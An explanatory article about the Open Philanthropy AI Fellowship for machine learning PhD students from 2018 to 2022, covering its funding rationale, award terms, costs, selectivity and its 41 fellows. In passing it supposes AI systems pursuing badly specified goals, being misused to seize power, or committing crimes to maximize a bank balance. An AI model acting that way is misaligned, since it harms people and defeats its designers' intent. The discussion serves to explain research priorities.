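# The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship for Machine Learning PhD Students, 2018–2022

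## What was the Open Phil AI Fellowship, and what did it pay for?

The Open Phil AI Fellowship was a grant program, run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, that paid for the doctorates of students in artificial intelligence and machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Open Philanthropy announced five classes of fellows between May 2018 and April 2022, a total of 41 students at universities in North America and Europe. It estimated the cost of the five classes at about $8.7 million in total. Open Philanthropy selected fellows partly for their interest in centering their research on the long-term, large-scale effects of AI, but let them choose their own research problems.

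### The funder

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook. It became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), less than a year before the first class of fellows.

Good Ventures funded the fellowship. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, in its account of a conversation with Tuna, reports that she and Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion through the foundation, which has no staff of its own. Open Philanthropy's staff looked for grants and recommended them to Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes the organization as having worked for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". This is why Open Philanthropy wrote in the fellowship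 announcements that it "recommended" the money, and why the same grants have separate entries in Good Ventures' records.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. In its press release, Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that it had once worked mainly with one donor but now advised many, and said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014. Funding for the fellowship, which had ended by then, comes to about 0.2 percent of that total.

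### Why a foundation paid for work on AI risk

Open Philanthropy chose which problems to work on by how important, neglected, and tractable they were. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organization, applied these criteria to AI and announced that it would be a major priority that year. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* based the case for importance on "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of it arriving within 20 years. He expected the results to be good on the whole, but thought they could be catastrophic if someone misused the technology to seize or abuse power, or if a highly capable system pursued a goal that its programmers had specified badly.

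Karnofsky considered these risks neglected because very little of the large, well-funded field of AI research dealt with them. The few organizations working on them had hardly any contact with people experienced in mainstream machine learning, and researchers in that field had little incentive to take an interest.

Tractability had long been his main reservation. He used to think the important methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that earlier technical work would be useless. He changed his mind because he thought transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and because conversations with researchers persuaded him there were already useful problems to work on. He also thought philanthropy was well suited to giving a young field steady, long-term support. He acknowledged that this was a bet others could reasonably dispute.

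A year later, Open Philanthropy had developed this bet into a plan for building a research field, which Daniel Dewey, its program officer in charge of AI risk, described in the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). He said a field needs professors who can take on students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where they meet, and that each of these is hard to get without the others. Open Philanthropy had so far supported students mainly through their professors. Its largest academic grants had gone to Stuart Russell and colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal. Dewey hoped to offer a fellowship directly to PhD students that fall. Open Philanthropy had never run one, and he expected the process to be "experimental and iterative".

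### What the fellowship meant by AI alignment

Open Philanthropy defined AI alignment on the fellowship's page as the problem of "creating AI systems that robustly try to do what their designers intended", and of keeping this true when the systems are much more capable than their designers across a broad range of tasks. The word "try" makes the definition about a system's aims, so a system that attempts the right task but fails for lack of skill could still count as aligned. "Robustly" means the aim must also hold in situations the designers did not foresee. AI safety research is a wider category that also covers misuse, in which a system does exactly what someone wants but what they want is harmful.

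Open Philanthropy explained its concern in the same place. It expected AI to become much more capable than any group of humans, quite possibly within a few decades. Such systems, acting for their designers, would probably come to account for most human influence over the world, so it would be very harmful if they pursued something other than what their designers intended. To find research topics, Open Philanthropy supposed that developers would build these systems with methods already in common use, and asked how those methods could go wrong. Its advisers, who were machine learning researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford, suggested topics, as did others in the field. Many of the topics fell into three areas.

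Researchers who work on reward learning try to have a system infer what people want. Developers usually train a system to maximize a score they have written down instead, which works for Go or an Atari game but works badly for goals that nobody can specify in full. Open Philanthropy gave the example of a system that might commit crimes if it were told to maximize the money in a bank account.

Reliability, which most researchers call robustness, is how well a system performs on inputs that are unlike its training data or that an adversary has chosen to make it fail. A model that does very well on familiar data can do arbitrarily badly on these inputs.

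Interpretability covers methods for inspecting what a trained model computes. Its use for alignment is partly indirect. For instance, if a system has learned a reward function from people, a supervisor who can read that function may be able to tell in advance whether it will lead to good behavior. Dewey had listed only reward learning and reliability as priorities in his 2017 talk.

Open Philanthropy presented these topics as examples and encouraged proposals on others. UCSB GradPost, a site for graduate students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, advertised the 2020 round as open to students interested in any research topic within AI.

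### Who usually pays for a machine learning doctorate

Only 7.5 percent of people who completed a US doctorate in computer and information sciences in 2024 had relied mainly on their own resources, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*. Research assistantships or similar posts were the main support for 57.7 percent, teaching for 15.9 percent, and fellowships, scholarships or dissertation grants for 14.9 percent. Many of these graduates will have been students during the fellowship's years, so the proportions are a fair guide to the period.

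A research assistantship ties a student's income to an advisor's grant. The advisor proposes a project to a government agency or a company and uses the grant to hire students to carry it out. *Graduate Support*, from the Computing Research Association's annual survey of computing departments, shows that outside sources paid for about 60 percent of research assistants at US departments in 2025, while universities paid for 99 percent of teaching assistants. *A Very General Guide to PhD and Fellowship Applications*, which a PhD student wrote for applicants, warns that the source of the money matters a great deal because funders award these grants to accomplish specific goals. A teaching assistant has more freedom to choose a research topic but has to spend hours every week on the class.

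In its advice to prospective students, CRA says a fellowship is generally the most desirable form of support because it leaves the most flexibility. It describes the fellowships that some departments offer as having "no strings attached", since the holder can work with any adviser. Outside fellowships offer similar freedom, but competition for them is stiff. This freedom could matter quite a lot to a student in 2018 who was curious about alignment, because few professors held grants that covered the subject. An adviser must still agree to supervise the work, but one who does not have to find the student's salary has one less reason to refuse. A student who wants an academic job must also still publish papers that other researchers value.

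### The terms of the award

Each fellow received a stipend of $40,000 a year, payment of tuition and fees, and $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research costs. GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a listing by the fellowship advice office at Rutgers University, gives the same amounts for the round that closed in October 2019, and UCSB GradPost lists them again for 2020. Full-time students in any country could apply. Support ran from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD. Bergal's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021), the call for the last class, offered up to five years of support, with possible renewal after that.

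The $40,000 stipend was comfortable by the standards of the field. Spread over twelve months, it comes to $30,000 for nine. Even in 2025–26, after several years of inflation, CRA put the median nine-month stipend at US computer science departments at about $27,400 for research assistants, $26,500 for teaching assistants, and $34,000 for students on full fellowships. The comparison is rough, and private universities pay well above these medians.

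Bergal invited students who already had funding to apply too if the program's mission and community appealed to them. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* describes plans for gatherings once or twice a year where fellows could learn about each other's work and meet other researchers with the same interests. The funder repeated these plans with each class through 2021 but left them out of the 2022 announcement.

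### The money, class by class

Open Philanthropy's list of grants has one entry for each class. The table shows the amount in each entry and the number of fellows named in that class's announcement. The cost per fellow is the amount divided by the number of fellows, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Class | Fellows named | Estimated cost | Cost per fellow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
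| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 5 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |
| All | 41 | $8,710,000 | $212,000 |

All of these amounts are estimates that Open Philanthropy made when it announced each class. They cover costs spread over five years, and Open Philanthropy did not know what universities would charge for tuition in later years or how exchange rates would move. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* added that the amount for that class might change as costs became final. The amount fellows eventually received could be higher or lower.

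The stipend and research money alone come to $250,000 over five years, at $50,000 a year, but only the 2019 class averages more than that per fellow, even with tuition included. This is probably because many fellows were partway through their degrees and had fewer than five years left to fund. The 2018 class included a student about to start at Berkeley and another in her second year at Stanford, and one member of the 2022 class was already in his fifth year. Differences in cost per fellow therefore reflect when students joined and what their universities charged, so they are a poor measure of how Open Philanthropy's generosity changed from year to year.

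The 2022 average is also uncertain because Open Philanthropy shared some of the cost. Five of the eleven fellows also held awards from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* records that the two funders split the cost of those five equally. The Future of Life Institute's own PhD fellowship, now paused, has almost identical terms, including the same $40,000 stipend and $10,000 research fund. The announcement does not specify whether the $1,840,000 includes the Future of Life Institute's half. If it does, the average in the table is correct. If the sum is Open Philanthropy's share alone, it paid for the equivalent of eight and a half fellows at about $216,000 each, which is close to the average for the whole program.

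Good Ventures' records differ from Open Philanthropy's only for the 2018 and 2021 classes. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists $1,135,000 for the same seven fellows, $110,000 less than Open Philanthropy's figure. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* reports $1,000,000 for four researchers but gives the names and biographies of five, while Good Ventures' page of the same title lists $1,300,000 for five.

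Neither organization has published a reason for the differences, so the explanations here are guesses. The $300,000 gap in 2021 is roughly one fellow's share, so a change in class size probably caused it. Open Philanthropy may have added a fifth fellow late and updated the list of names but not the budget, or one of the five may have given up the money after the announcement. The 2018 gap could be an ordinary revision of the tuition estimate that was entered in only one of the two records. Using Good Ventures' figures for both years raises the total from $8.71 million to $8.9 million, so the uncertainty hardly affects the estimate of the program's size.

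In 2018 Open Philanthropy also recommended about $159,000 over two years in scholarships for two AI researchers outside the fellowship, whom it did not name. The money was for tuition, fees, living expenses and travel during their degrees. That is roughly $40,000 a year each, including tuition, well below what a fellow received. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to help the field of technical AI safety grow by supporting "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers", presumably meaning people who shared its concerns. The fellowship's selection criteria similarly included an interest in working on the long-term effects of AI.

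## How were fellows chosen, and who were they?

Open Philanthropy looked for applicants with academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in putting the long-term, large-scale effects of AI at the center of their research. It repeated these criteria in every announcement from the 2018 class to the 2022 class. The last criterion required only an interest, so a student could meet it without having worked on AI safety.

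The selection criteria stayed the same for five years, but the kind of fellow chosen changed. Only three of the first 30 fellows had profiles that described their research in terms of alignment when Open Philanthropy announced them, compared with seven of the 11 in the last class.

### What applicants had to show

Applicants saw the fourth criterion worded in several ways. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) described it as interest in "increasing the probability of positive outcomes from transformative AI", and did not list careful reasoning as a criterion. Bergal, who publicized the last round on a mailing list for women in machine learning, wrote of students who wanted to make AI's long-term impacts "a focus" of their work, while the announcements used "a central focus". These were short advertisements, so the differences are weak evidence of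 how Open Philanthropy judged applications.

The process took about half a year. In the last round, students had to apply by October 29, 2021, and their referees had one more week to send letters. Open Philanthropy announced the class the following April. Anyone hoping to start a PhD in the fall of 2022 therefore had to apply before most universities had made their offers. Six of the 41 fellows were incoming students.

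A professor's letter is good evidence of academic excellence and technical knowledge, but weaker evidence of interest in the long-term effects of AI, which few machine learning professors discussed with their students in 2018. Open Philanthropy probably had to judge that interest mostly from what applicants wrote about themselves.

Dewey was the grant investigator, the staff member who examined the proposed grant, for the 2018, 2019 and 2021 classes. He shared the role with Catherine Olsson in 2020, and Open Philanthropy did not name an investigator in the 2022 announcement. Open Philanthropy did not explain in any of the announcements how it weighed the four criteria against each other. The best evidence is the classes it chose, and the first class suggests that it would have preferred a brilliant student with a mild interest in the subject to a good student with a strong one.

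### The broad mandate and the example topics

Open Philanthropy gave fellows a "broad mandate" to work out which kinds of research were most valuable, discuss their ideas with like-minded students and professors, and then do whatever they thought would most improve the outcome of progress in AI. It also wanted them to form a community with a culture of trust and debate. Because they chose their own projects, selecting the fellows was Open Philanthropy's main chance to influence the research it funded.

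Open Philanthropy listed reward learning, reliability and interpretability as example areas on the fellowship's page, and the three overlap. For instance, an unreliable system might learn the wrong objective, and a person might supervise a system better if they could inspect how it reached a decision.

Open Philanthropy told applicants that the papers cited on the page were probably not the best ones, and that the selection leaned towards recent work, deep learning, and researchers its staff had talked to. It strongly expected fellows to find lines of work very different from its examples.

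Open Philanthropy gave only the employers of the technical advisers behind the list, but their names are fairly easy to guess. In announcing a grant from Open Philanthropy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2016), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, named four of the funder's technical advisers: Christopher Olah at Google Brain, Dario Amodei at OpenAI, Paul Christiano at UC Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford. Christiano moved to OpenAI in 2017, so by the first round all four worked at the places on the fellowship's page. They had also written the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with John Schulman and Dan Mané. The paper presented safety as a set of problems that ordinary machine learning researchers could work on, and the fellowship's page treats alignment the same way.

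Applicants in different years may have read different versions of the page. One version lists Anthropic among the groups working on alignment, but Anthropic was founded in 2021, after the first four rounds had closed. The same list includes Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley, where he had become a professor.

### How hard was it to get in?

Open Philanthropy published the number of applicants for every class except the last. The table lists five fellows for 2021 because that year's announcement has five profiles.

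| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Fellows as a share of applicants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | more than 180 | 7 | about 3.9% |
| 2019 | more than 175 | 8 | about 4.6% |
| 2020 | more than 380 | 10 | about 2.6% |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | about 1.3% |
| 2022 | not published | 11 | unknown |

If the 2021 class had only four members, as the text of its announcement states, 1.0 percent of that year's applications succeeded. The first four rounds together drew more than 1,130 applications and produced 30 fellows, about one for every 38 applications. If some students applied more than once, the odds for any one person were a little better.

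The acceptance rate first fell because applications more than doubled between the 2019 and 2020 classes. It fell again in 2021 because Open Philanthropy chose half as many fellows as in 2020, from only slightly more applicants. It evidently had no fixed number of places to fill. It may have found fewer people it wanted that year, had less money to spend, or lost some of its choices to other funders.

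These rates make the fellowship look about as selective as anything in academia, but they depend heavily on who applied. Open Philanthropy offered a generous stipend to students working on any topic in AI, so many applicants may have had little interest in its long-term effects. The Future of Life Institute ran a narrower competition for the 2022 academic year, open only to people who said they planned to work on "AI existential safety". *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reports that it drew almost 100 applications and that nine people, eight of them PhD students, won awards, a success rate of about 9 percent.

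For the 2020 and 2021 classes, Open Philanthropy mostly chose students who were not already committed to alignment, even though it had nearly 400 applicants for ten places or fewer. Either few good applicants were committed to alignment, or Open Philanthropy did not prefer those who were. It is hard to tell which without figures on what the rejected applicants wanted to study.

### The 41 fellows

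The table gives each fellow's university and the advisers named in the announcement. Most fellows without a named adviser had not started their PhD or had only recently begun.

| Class | Fellow | University | Advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Aditi Raghunathan | Stanford | Percy Liang |
| 2018 | Chris Maddison | Oxford | Yee Whye Teh, Arnaud Doucet |
| 2018 | Felix Berkenkamp | ETH Zurich | Andreas Krause, Angela Schoellig |
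| 2018 | Jon Gauthier | MIT | Roger Levy, Joshua Tenenbaum |
| 2018 | Michael Janner | UC Berkeley | – |
| 2018 | Noam Brown | Carnegie Mellon | Tuomas Sandholm |
| 2018 | Ruth Fong | Oxford | Andrea Vedaldi |
| 2019 | Aidan Gomez | Oxford | Yarin Gal, Yee Whye Teh |
| 2019 | Andrew Ilyas | MIT | – |
| 2019 | Julius Adebayo | MIT | – |
| 2019 | Lydia T. Liu | UC Berkeley | Moritz Hardt, Michael I. Jordan |
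| 2019 | Max Simchowitz | UC Berkeley | Benjamin Recht, Michael I. Jordan |
| 2019 | Pratyusha Kalluri | Stanford | Stefano Ermon, Dan Jurafsky |
| 2019 | Siddharth Karamcheti | Stanford | – |
| 2019 | Smitha Milli | UC Berkeley | Moritz Hardt, Anca Dragan |
| 2020 | Alex Tamkin | Stanford | Noah Goodman |
| 2020 | Clare Lyle | Oxford | Yarin Gal, Marta Kwiatkowska |
| 2020 | Cody Coleman | Stanford | Matei Zaharia, Peter Bailis |
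| 2020 | Dami Choi | Toronto | David Duvenaud, Chris Maddison |
| 2020 | Dan Hendrycks | UC Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt, Dawn Song |
| 2020 | Ethan Perez | New York University | Kyunghyun Cho, Douwe Kiela |
| 2020 | Frances Ding | UC Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt, Moritz Hardt |
| 2020 | Leqi Liu | Carnegie Mellon | Zachary Lipton |
| 2020 | Peter Henderson | Stanford | Dan Jurafsky |
| 2020 | Stanislav Fort | Stanford | Surya Ganguli |
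| 2021 | Collin Burns | UC Berkeley | – |
| 2021 | Jared Quincy Davis | Stanford | – |
| 2021 | Jesse Mu | Stanford | Noah Goodman |
| 2021 | Meena Jagadeesan | UC Berkeley | Moritz Hardt, Michael I. Jordan, Jacob Steinhardt |
| 2021 | Tan Zhi-Xuan | MIT | Vikash Mansinghka, Joshua Tenenbaum |
| 2022 | Adam Gleave | UC Berkeley | – |
| 2022 | Cassidy Laidlaw | UC Berkeley | Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan |
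| 2022 | Cynthia Chen | ETH Zurich | Andreas Krause |
| 2022 | Daniel Kunin | Stanford | Surya Ganguli, Daniel Yamins |
| 2022 | Erik Jenner | UC Berkeley | – |
| 2022 | Johannes Treutlein | UC Berkeley | – |
| 2022 | Lauro Langosco | Cambridge | David Krueger |
| 2022 | Maksym Andriushchenko | EPFL | Nicolas Flammarion |
| 2022 | Qian Huang | Stanford | Jure Leskovec, Percy Liang |
| 2022 | Usman Anwar | Cambridge | David Krueger |
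| 2022 | Zhijing Jin | Max Planck Institute and ETH Zurich | Bernhard Schölkopf, Rada Mihalcea, Mrinmaya Sachan, Ryan Cotterell |

More than half of the fellows were at two universities in the San Francisco Bay Area, Berkeley (12) and Stanford (11). MIT and Oxford had four each.

Moritz Hardt, who works on the social effects of machine learning, supervised four fellows, and Michael I. Jordan and Steinhardt supervised three each. Steinhardt had advised Open Philanthropy on AI before it funded his students, though the announcements don't indicate that he helped choose them. Maddison appears in the table twice, as a fellow in 2018 and as Choi's co-supervisor in 2020. His move from fellow to supervisor is an early, small example of what Dewey had hoped for when he argued that a field needs professors who can take on students.

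### From poker to reward learning: the first four classes

The 2018 class included Brown and Maddison, who had already helped build two of the best-known AI systems of the time. Brown had created Libratus, the first AI to defeat top humans at no-limit poker, and had earlier studied algorithmic trading at the Federal Reserve. Maddison was a founding member of the project behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, and worked at DeepMind as a research scientist while studying at Oxford. Each had won a best paper award at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and neither's profile mentions safety.

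Others in the class did research closer to the example topics. Raghunathan wanted machine learning systems to be provably reliable and fair, especially when an adversary attacks them. Berkenkamp worked on robots that could learn in uncertain surroundings with theoretical guarantees of safety, and Fong worked on explaining what neural networks represent internally. Gauthier and Janner were more interested in human intelligence. Gauthier modeled how people acquire language, and Janner hoped to reproduce how flexibly they solve problems. Nobody in the class described research on reward learning, although it was the first topic on Open Philanthropy's list.

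Milli brought that topic into the program in 2019, studying how a system can learn what a user prefers when the user behaves irrationally, and how it can make the right decision when people change their behavior in response to it. Gomez, another fellow in the 2019 class, sought to scale single neural networks towards trillions of parameters and hundreds of tasks. This is capabilities research by most definitions, although his profile also describes a "humanist stance" on the risks of machine learning.

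Open Philanthropy seems to have interpreted its criterion of "long-term, large-scale impacts" broadly when it chose the 2019 class. Lydia Liu wanted learning algorithms to have a positive long-term effect on society, and Kalluri hoped that interpretability would help bring about a "more radical and equitable AI future". These are long-term concerns, but they are very different from the scenario on the fellowship's page, in which AI systems come to account for most human influence over the world.

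Several fellows in the 2020 class, the largest up to then, were working on problems that alignment researchers would recognize. Hendrycks aimed to break safe AI down into concrete parts and was building tests of how well a model's behavior agrees with human values. Perez wanted to develop learning methods that could eventually answer questions people cannot. Standard supervised learning copies answers that people have already given, so it has no examples for these questions. This matters for alignment because designers who cannot check a system's answers have trouble telling whether it is doing what they intended. Leqi Liu was working on ways to infer people's preferences from their behavior.

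The rest of the class was as varied as before. Coleman wanted to make state-of-the-art models cheaper to produce. Fort studied why deep learning works and applied machine learning to subjects from X-ray astrophysics to quantum computing. Henderson worked on reliable decision-making systems and on the use of machine learning in law and government.

The 2021 class was the smallest, and its members had very different reasons for being interested in AI. Burns, who had not yet started at Berkeley, wanted to do foundational work on making systems trustworthy and aligned with human values. Zhi-Xuan was trying to infer people's goals and values by modeling how they reason with limited time and information. Davis was drawn to AI because it might speed up technological progress, and he worked on the computing problems that stood in the way. The fellowship's broad mandate apparently allowed for that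 motivation, though someone worried mainly about catastrophic risk might have counted it against him.

### The class of 2022

The last class looks quite different. Langosco named AI alignment as his main research interest. Jenner was looking for alignment methods that could scale to arbitrarily powerful systems. Gleave, already in the fifth year of his PhD, had shown that an AI player could make an opponent fail by behaving in ways that looked almost random. He was testing whether narrowly superhuman systems had the same weakness.

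Many of these students had trained at organizations that specialized in the subject. Chen, Jenner and Langosco had worked or interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Russell, the center's founder, co-advised Laidlaw. No profile from the first four classes mentions the center. Open Philanthropy had given the center one of its largest early academic grants, so by 2022 it was choosing fellows from a field that its money had helped to build. The increase in fellows with this background suggests that the supply of committed applicants had grown, although a stronger preference for them would have produced the same result.

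Open Philanthropy still chose other kinds of student. Kunin used physics to study how neural networks learn, and Andriushchenko worked on robustness and had helped develop RobustBench, a standard test of it. Both would have fitted easily into an earlier class. Laidlaw deferred his fellowship until 2023.

### The five fellows with a second funder

The five fellows whose cost Open Philanthropy shared with the Future of Life Institute were Chen, Jenner, Treutlein, Anwar and Jin. The 2022 announcement calls them Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellows, after the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who funded the awards. "Postdoctoral" is a mistake, since Jones lists all five as PhD fellows and names only one postdoctoral fellow that year, Nisan Stiennon. None of the five appears among the winners on the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page. Jin's own institute,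 the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recorded the award as a PhD fellowship in *Zhijing Jin, Future of Life Institute, Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI* (2022). The error slightly affects how to read the budget, because the Future of Life Institute pays its postdoctoral fellows a stipend of $80,000 a year, twice what it pays PhD students.

The two funders had different requirements. On its *Technical PhD Fellowships* page, the Future of Life Institute defines existential safety research as work on how AI could cause a catastrophe that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, or technical work that could make this extremely unlikely. Interpretability research counts to the extent that it helps researchers foresee such a catastrophe. Reducing discrimination in systems that predict reoffending, or making AI more competent in general, qualifies only as part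 of a coherent plan for reducing existential risk. Several earlier Open Philanthropy fellows, such as Lydia Liu and Gomez, would have had to show that their research was part of such a plan before the Institute could fund them.

A panel of 25 outside academics chose the Future of Life Institute's winners. Five of its eight PhD fellows were also on Open Philanthropy's list, a large overlap for two separate competitions. Applications for both closed on the same day in October 2021, so students who wanted to work on AI risk could easily apply to both. The funders may have chosen independently and shared the cost after finding the same names on both lists, or they may have compared candidates earlier. Almost half of Open Philanthropy's last class had also met another funder's much stricter requirements for the purpose of their work.

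### Counting the word "align"

A simple measure of the change is the number of profiles that use some form of the word "align" to describe the fellow's own research. None of the seven profiles from 2018 does. One does in each of the next three classes (Milli of eight in 2019, Hendrycks of ten in 2020, and Burns of five in 2021). In 2022, seven of 11 do: Laidlaw, Chen, Jenner, Langosco, Huang, Anwar and Jin.

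The classes are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If the ten profiles with the word were scattered at random among the 41 fellows, seven or more would fall in the last class only about once in 800 tries. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence against chance, because the sharp break in 2022 prompted the comparison.

A more serious problem is that some of the increase may be old research under a new name. The profiles are only a few sentences long, and researchers describe their work in whatever terms are current. Jin's profile presents robustness and explainability as part of "inner alignment", a term alignment researchers use for the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective it was trained on. Raghunathan and Fong worked on robustness and explanation in 2018 without calling either alignment. "Reliable", "robust" and related words appear in seven of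 the first 30 profiles, more than twice as many as contain "align".

The word count also includes one doubtful case and misses others. Huang wanted to align machine reasoning with human reasoning, which is not obviously about a system's aims. Gleave and Treutlein were plainly working on safety but did not use the word. Counting by subject would drop Huang and add those two, for a total of eight in 2022. By the same standard, Perez, Leqi Liu and Zhi-Xuan belong with Milli, Hendrycks and Burns, which makes six of the first 30 fellows. Adding Berkenkamp and Karamcheti, who wanted robots or other agents to act safely, makes eight. Counted by subject, the proportion therefore rose from roughly a quarter to almost three-quarters, a smaller rise than in the word count but still a large one.

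Seven of the first 30 profiles mention fairness, equity or the effects of machine learning on society. None of the 2022 profiles does, although Jones describes Jin's research as partly about language technology for social good. A change in vocabulary is unlikely to explain this. More likely, Open Philanthropy chose fewer people from that area, or fewer of them applied.

The shared funding explains some of the shift, but probably not all of it. Four of the five fellows with a second funder have "align" in their profiles, which is unsurprising because they had just promised to work on existential safety. Of the six whom only Open Philanthropy funded, three do, or two without Huang. That is still a much higher proportion than the three in 30 from the earlier classes, though six people are too few for a precise estimate.

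## Why fund strong students who had not committed to safety research?

Open Philanthropy funded these students because it thought that most of the people who could make advanced AI safe were already in machine learning, but few of them were working on the problem. It expected some strong students to take up alignment if they had money, freedom and peers with the same interest. It also expected some of them to go on to run university groups and industry labs, and their reputations to make the subject more respectable. Karnofsky and Dewey explained this reasoning piecemeal in talks, interviews and yearly reports from 2016 onwards.

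### Building the field early

In his 2017 talk, Dewey worried that transformative AI might arrive somewhat by surprise, when hardly anyone had spent a career thinking about its long-term effects. He thought a good outcome was much more likely if a field of experts had already existed for years, giving its members time to criticize each other's work.

Karnofsky took the same view in February 2018 in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast episode from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He said that field building was Open Philanthropy's core intervention in AI, and that he wanted what was then a small fringe community to become a major academic field of perhaps hundreds or thousands of people. He didn't think anyone could plan in detail for a technology that did not exist yet, but he expected people who had thought for years about what could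 go wrong to be useful however the technology turned out.

Field building also gave Open Philanthropy something it could measure, the size and quality of the field. As Dewey pointed out, nobody can rerun history to see which grant improved the long-term future. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that he was happy to see more people doing AI safety research than before, especially with Open Philanthropy's money, though he called this an intermediate result. It is a rather weak one, because the number of safety researchers could grow a lot without AI becoming any safer.

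Dewey was much more confident about building a field for alignment than for AI strategy, the study of how governments and companies should respond to powerful AI. He thought machine learning departments already had people with the right skills for alignment, but he did not know where to find such people for strategy. This probably explains why Open Philanthropy offered its first fellowship to machine learning students, who mainly lacked a reason to use their skills on alignment.

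### From professors to students

Open Philanthropy began by funding senior researchers. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* lists about $11 million in AI grants for 2016, almost three-quarters of which went to the academic centers in Berkeley and Montreal. His *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* gives a total of about $40 million for 2017, including a single $30 million grant to OpenAI. Another $6.5 million paid for technical safety research at MIRI, Berkeley AI Research and Percy Liang's lab at Stanford. Raghunathan, one of Liang's students, became a fellow in 2018.

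The estimated cost of the first class of fellows was small compared with these grants, at about 3 percent of what Open Philanthropy had recommended for AI in 2017.

Open Philanthropy had some evidence that mainstream researchers would listen. Before announcing AI as a priority in 2016, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked to talk with 35 researchers they did not know well, and 25 agreed, about three-quarters of them senior. Most had not thought much about the risks, but those with a view were generally supportive, and Open Philanthropy met fewer strong skeptics than it had expected.

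These conversations probably made the field look friendlier than it was. A few prominent researchers whom Open Philanthropy expected to be skeptical declined to talk. Karnofsky also told Wiblin and Harris that people hesitate to criticize philanthropists because they want to stay on their good side. Researchers who thought the whole concern was silly therefore had good reason to soften their criticism.

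Dewey had similar evidence from a workshop that Open Philanthropy held for grantees and potential grantees. He said the academics there quickly became interested in the alignment problem and were exploring ideas close to their earlier work, but from an angle closer to Open Philanthropy's concerns. Since they had grants or might get them, they may have had an incentive to show interest.

A professor usually has a lab and a reputation built around an existing topic, while a new PhD student can still choose what to work on. Dewey expected many of the best ideas to come from students, because they would start thinking about alignment earlier in their careers and could try a wider variety of problems. Dewey thought training students was among the best options even if transformative AI could arrive within 20 years, since PhD students already had many of the necessary skills and could start on alignment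 right away.

The plan to produce new professors needed more time. A student who started in 2018 and took five years would finish in 2023. Even if that student became a professor immediately, their first PhD students would graduate in about 2028, and those students' students in about 2033. Dewey was thinking about AI that might arrive by 2036, which left time for about two further generations of students.

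### Turning interest into work

In *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, held soon after Open Philanthropy announced the first class of fellows, the philosopher William MacAskill asked Karnofsky which promising grants the audience might not know about. Karnofsky named the fellowship first. He called the fellows some of the best AI researchers for their career stage and praised their open-mindedness about less mainstream parts of AI, such as alignment. He hoped they would learn from people already working on safety and become some of the best safety researchers themselves.

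Being open to safety research is much less than being committed to it, so the fellowship itself had to build that commitment. Most good machine learning students could already expect a salary elsewhere, so meeting other fellows and safety researchers may have been a more unusual benefit than the money. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* mentions a retreat for the fellows. A student with nobody in their department to talk to about alignment could find people to discuss it with there.

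Fellows had limited opportunity to learn about alignment from each other, because few members of the first four classes worked on it when they were chosen. Newcomers would have had to learn the subject mainly from the outside researchers whom Open Philanthropy introduced to them.

Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that Open Philanthropy's default was to find someone who was already excellent and already shared its aims, then support them with very few strings attached. The fellowship also gave talented people freedom, but many fellows did not yet clearly share Open Philanthropy's aims.

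In the same interview he described the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which picks outstanding scientists and gives them fairly similar amounts of money. The fellowship looks a lot like that program, but the institute has an easier goal. It wants good basic science, so almost any discovery its scientists make counts as a success. Open Philanthropy needed its fellows to move towards a particular subject that most of their colleagues ignored.

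### Making safety respectable

Karnofsky told MacAskill he also wanted people in AI to know that working on safety was a "good career move". For this purpose, the fellows' talent mattered at least as much as their commitment to safety. Machine learning students had heard of AlphaGo and Libratus, so they were more likely to notice a fellowship awarded to Maddison and Brown than one awarded to unknown students with firm views about AI risk.

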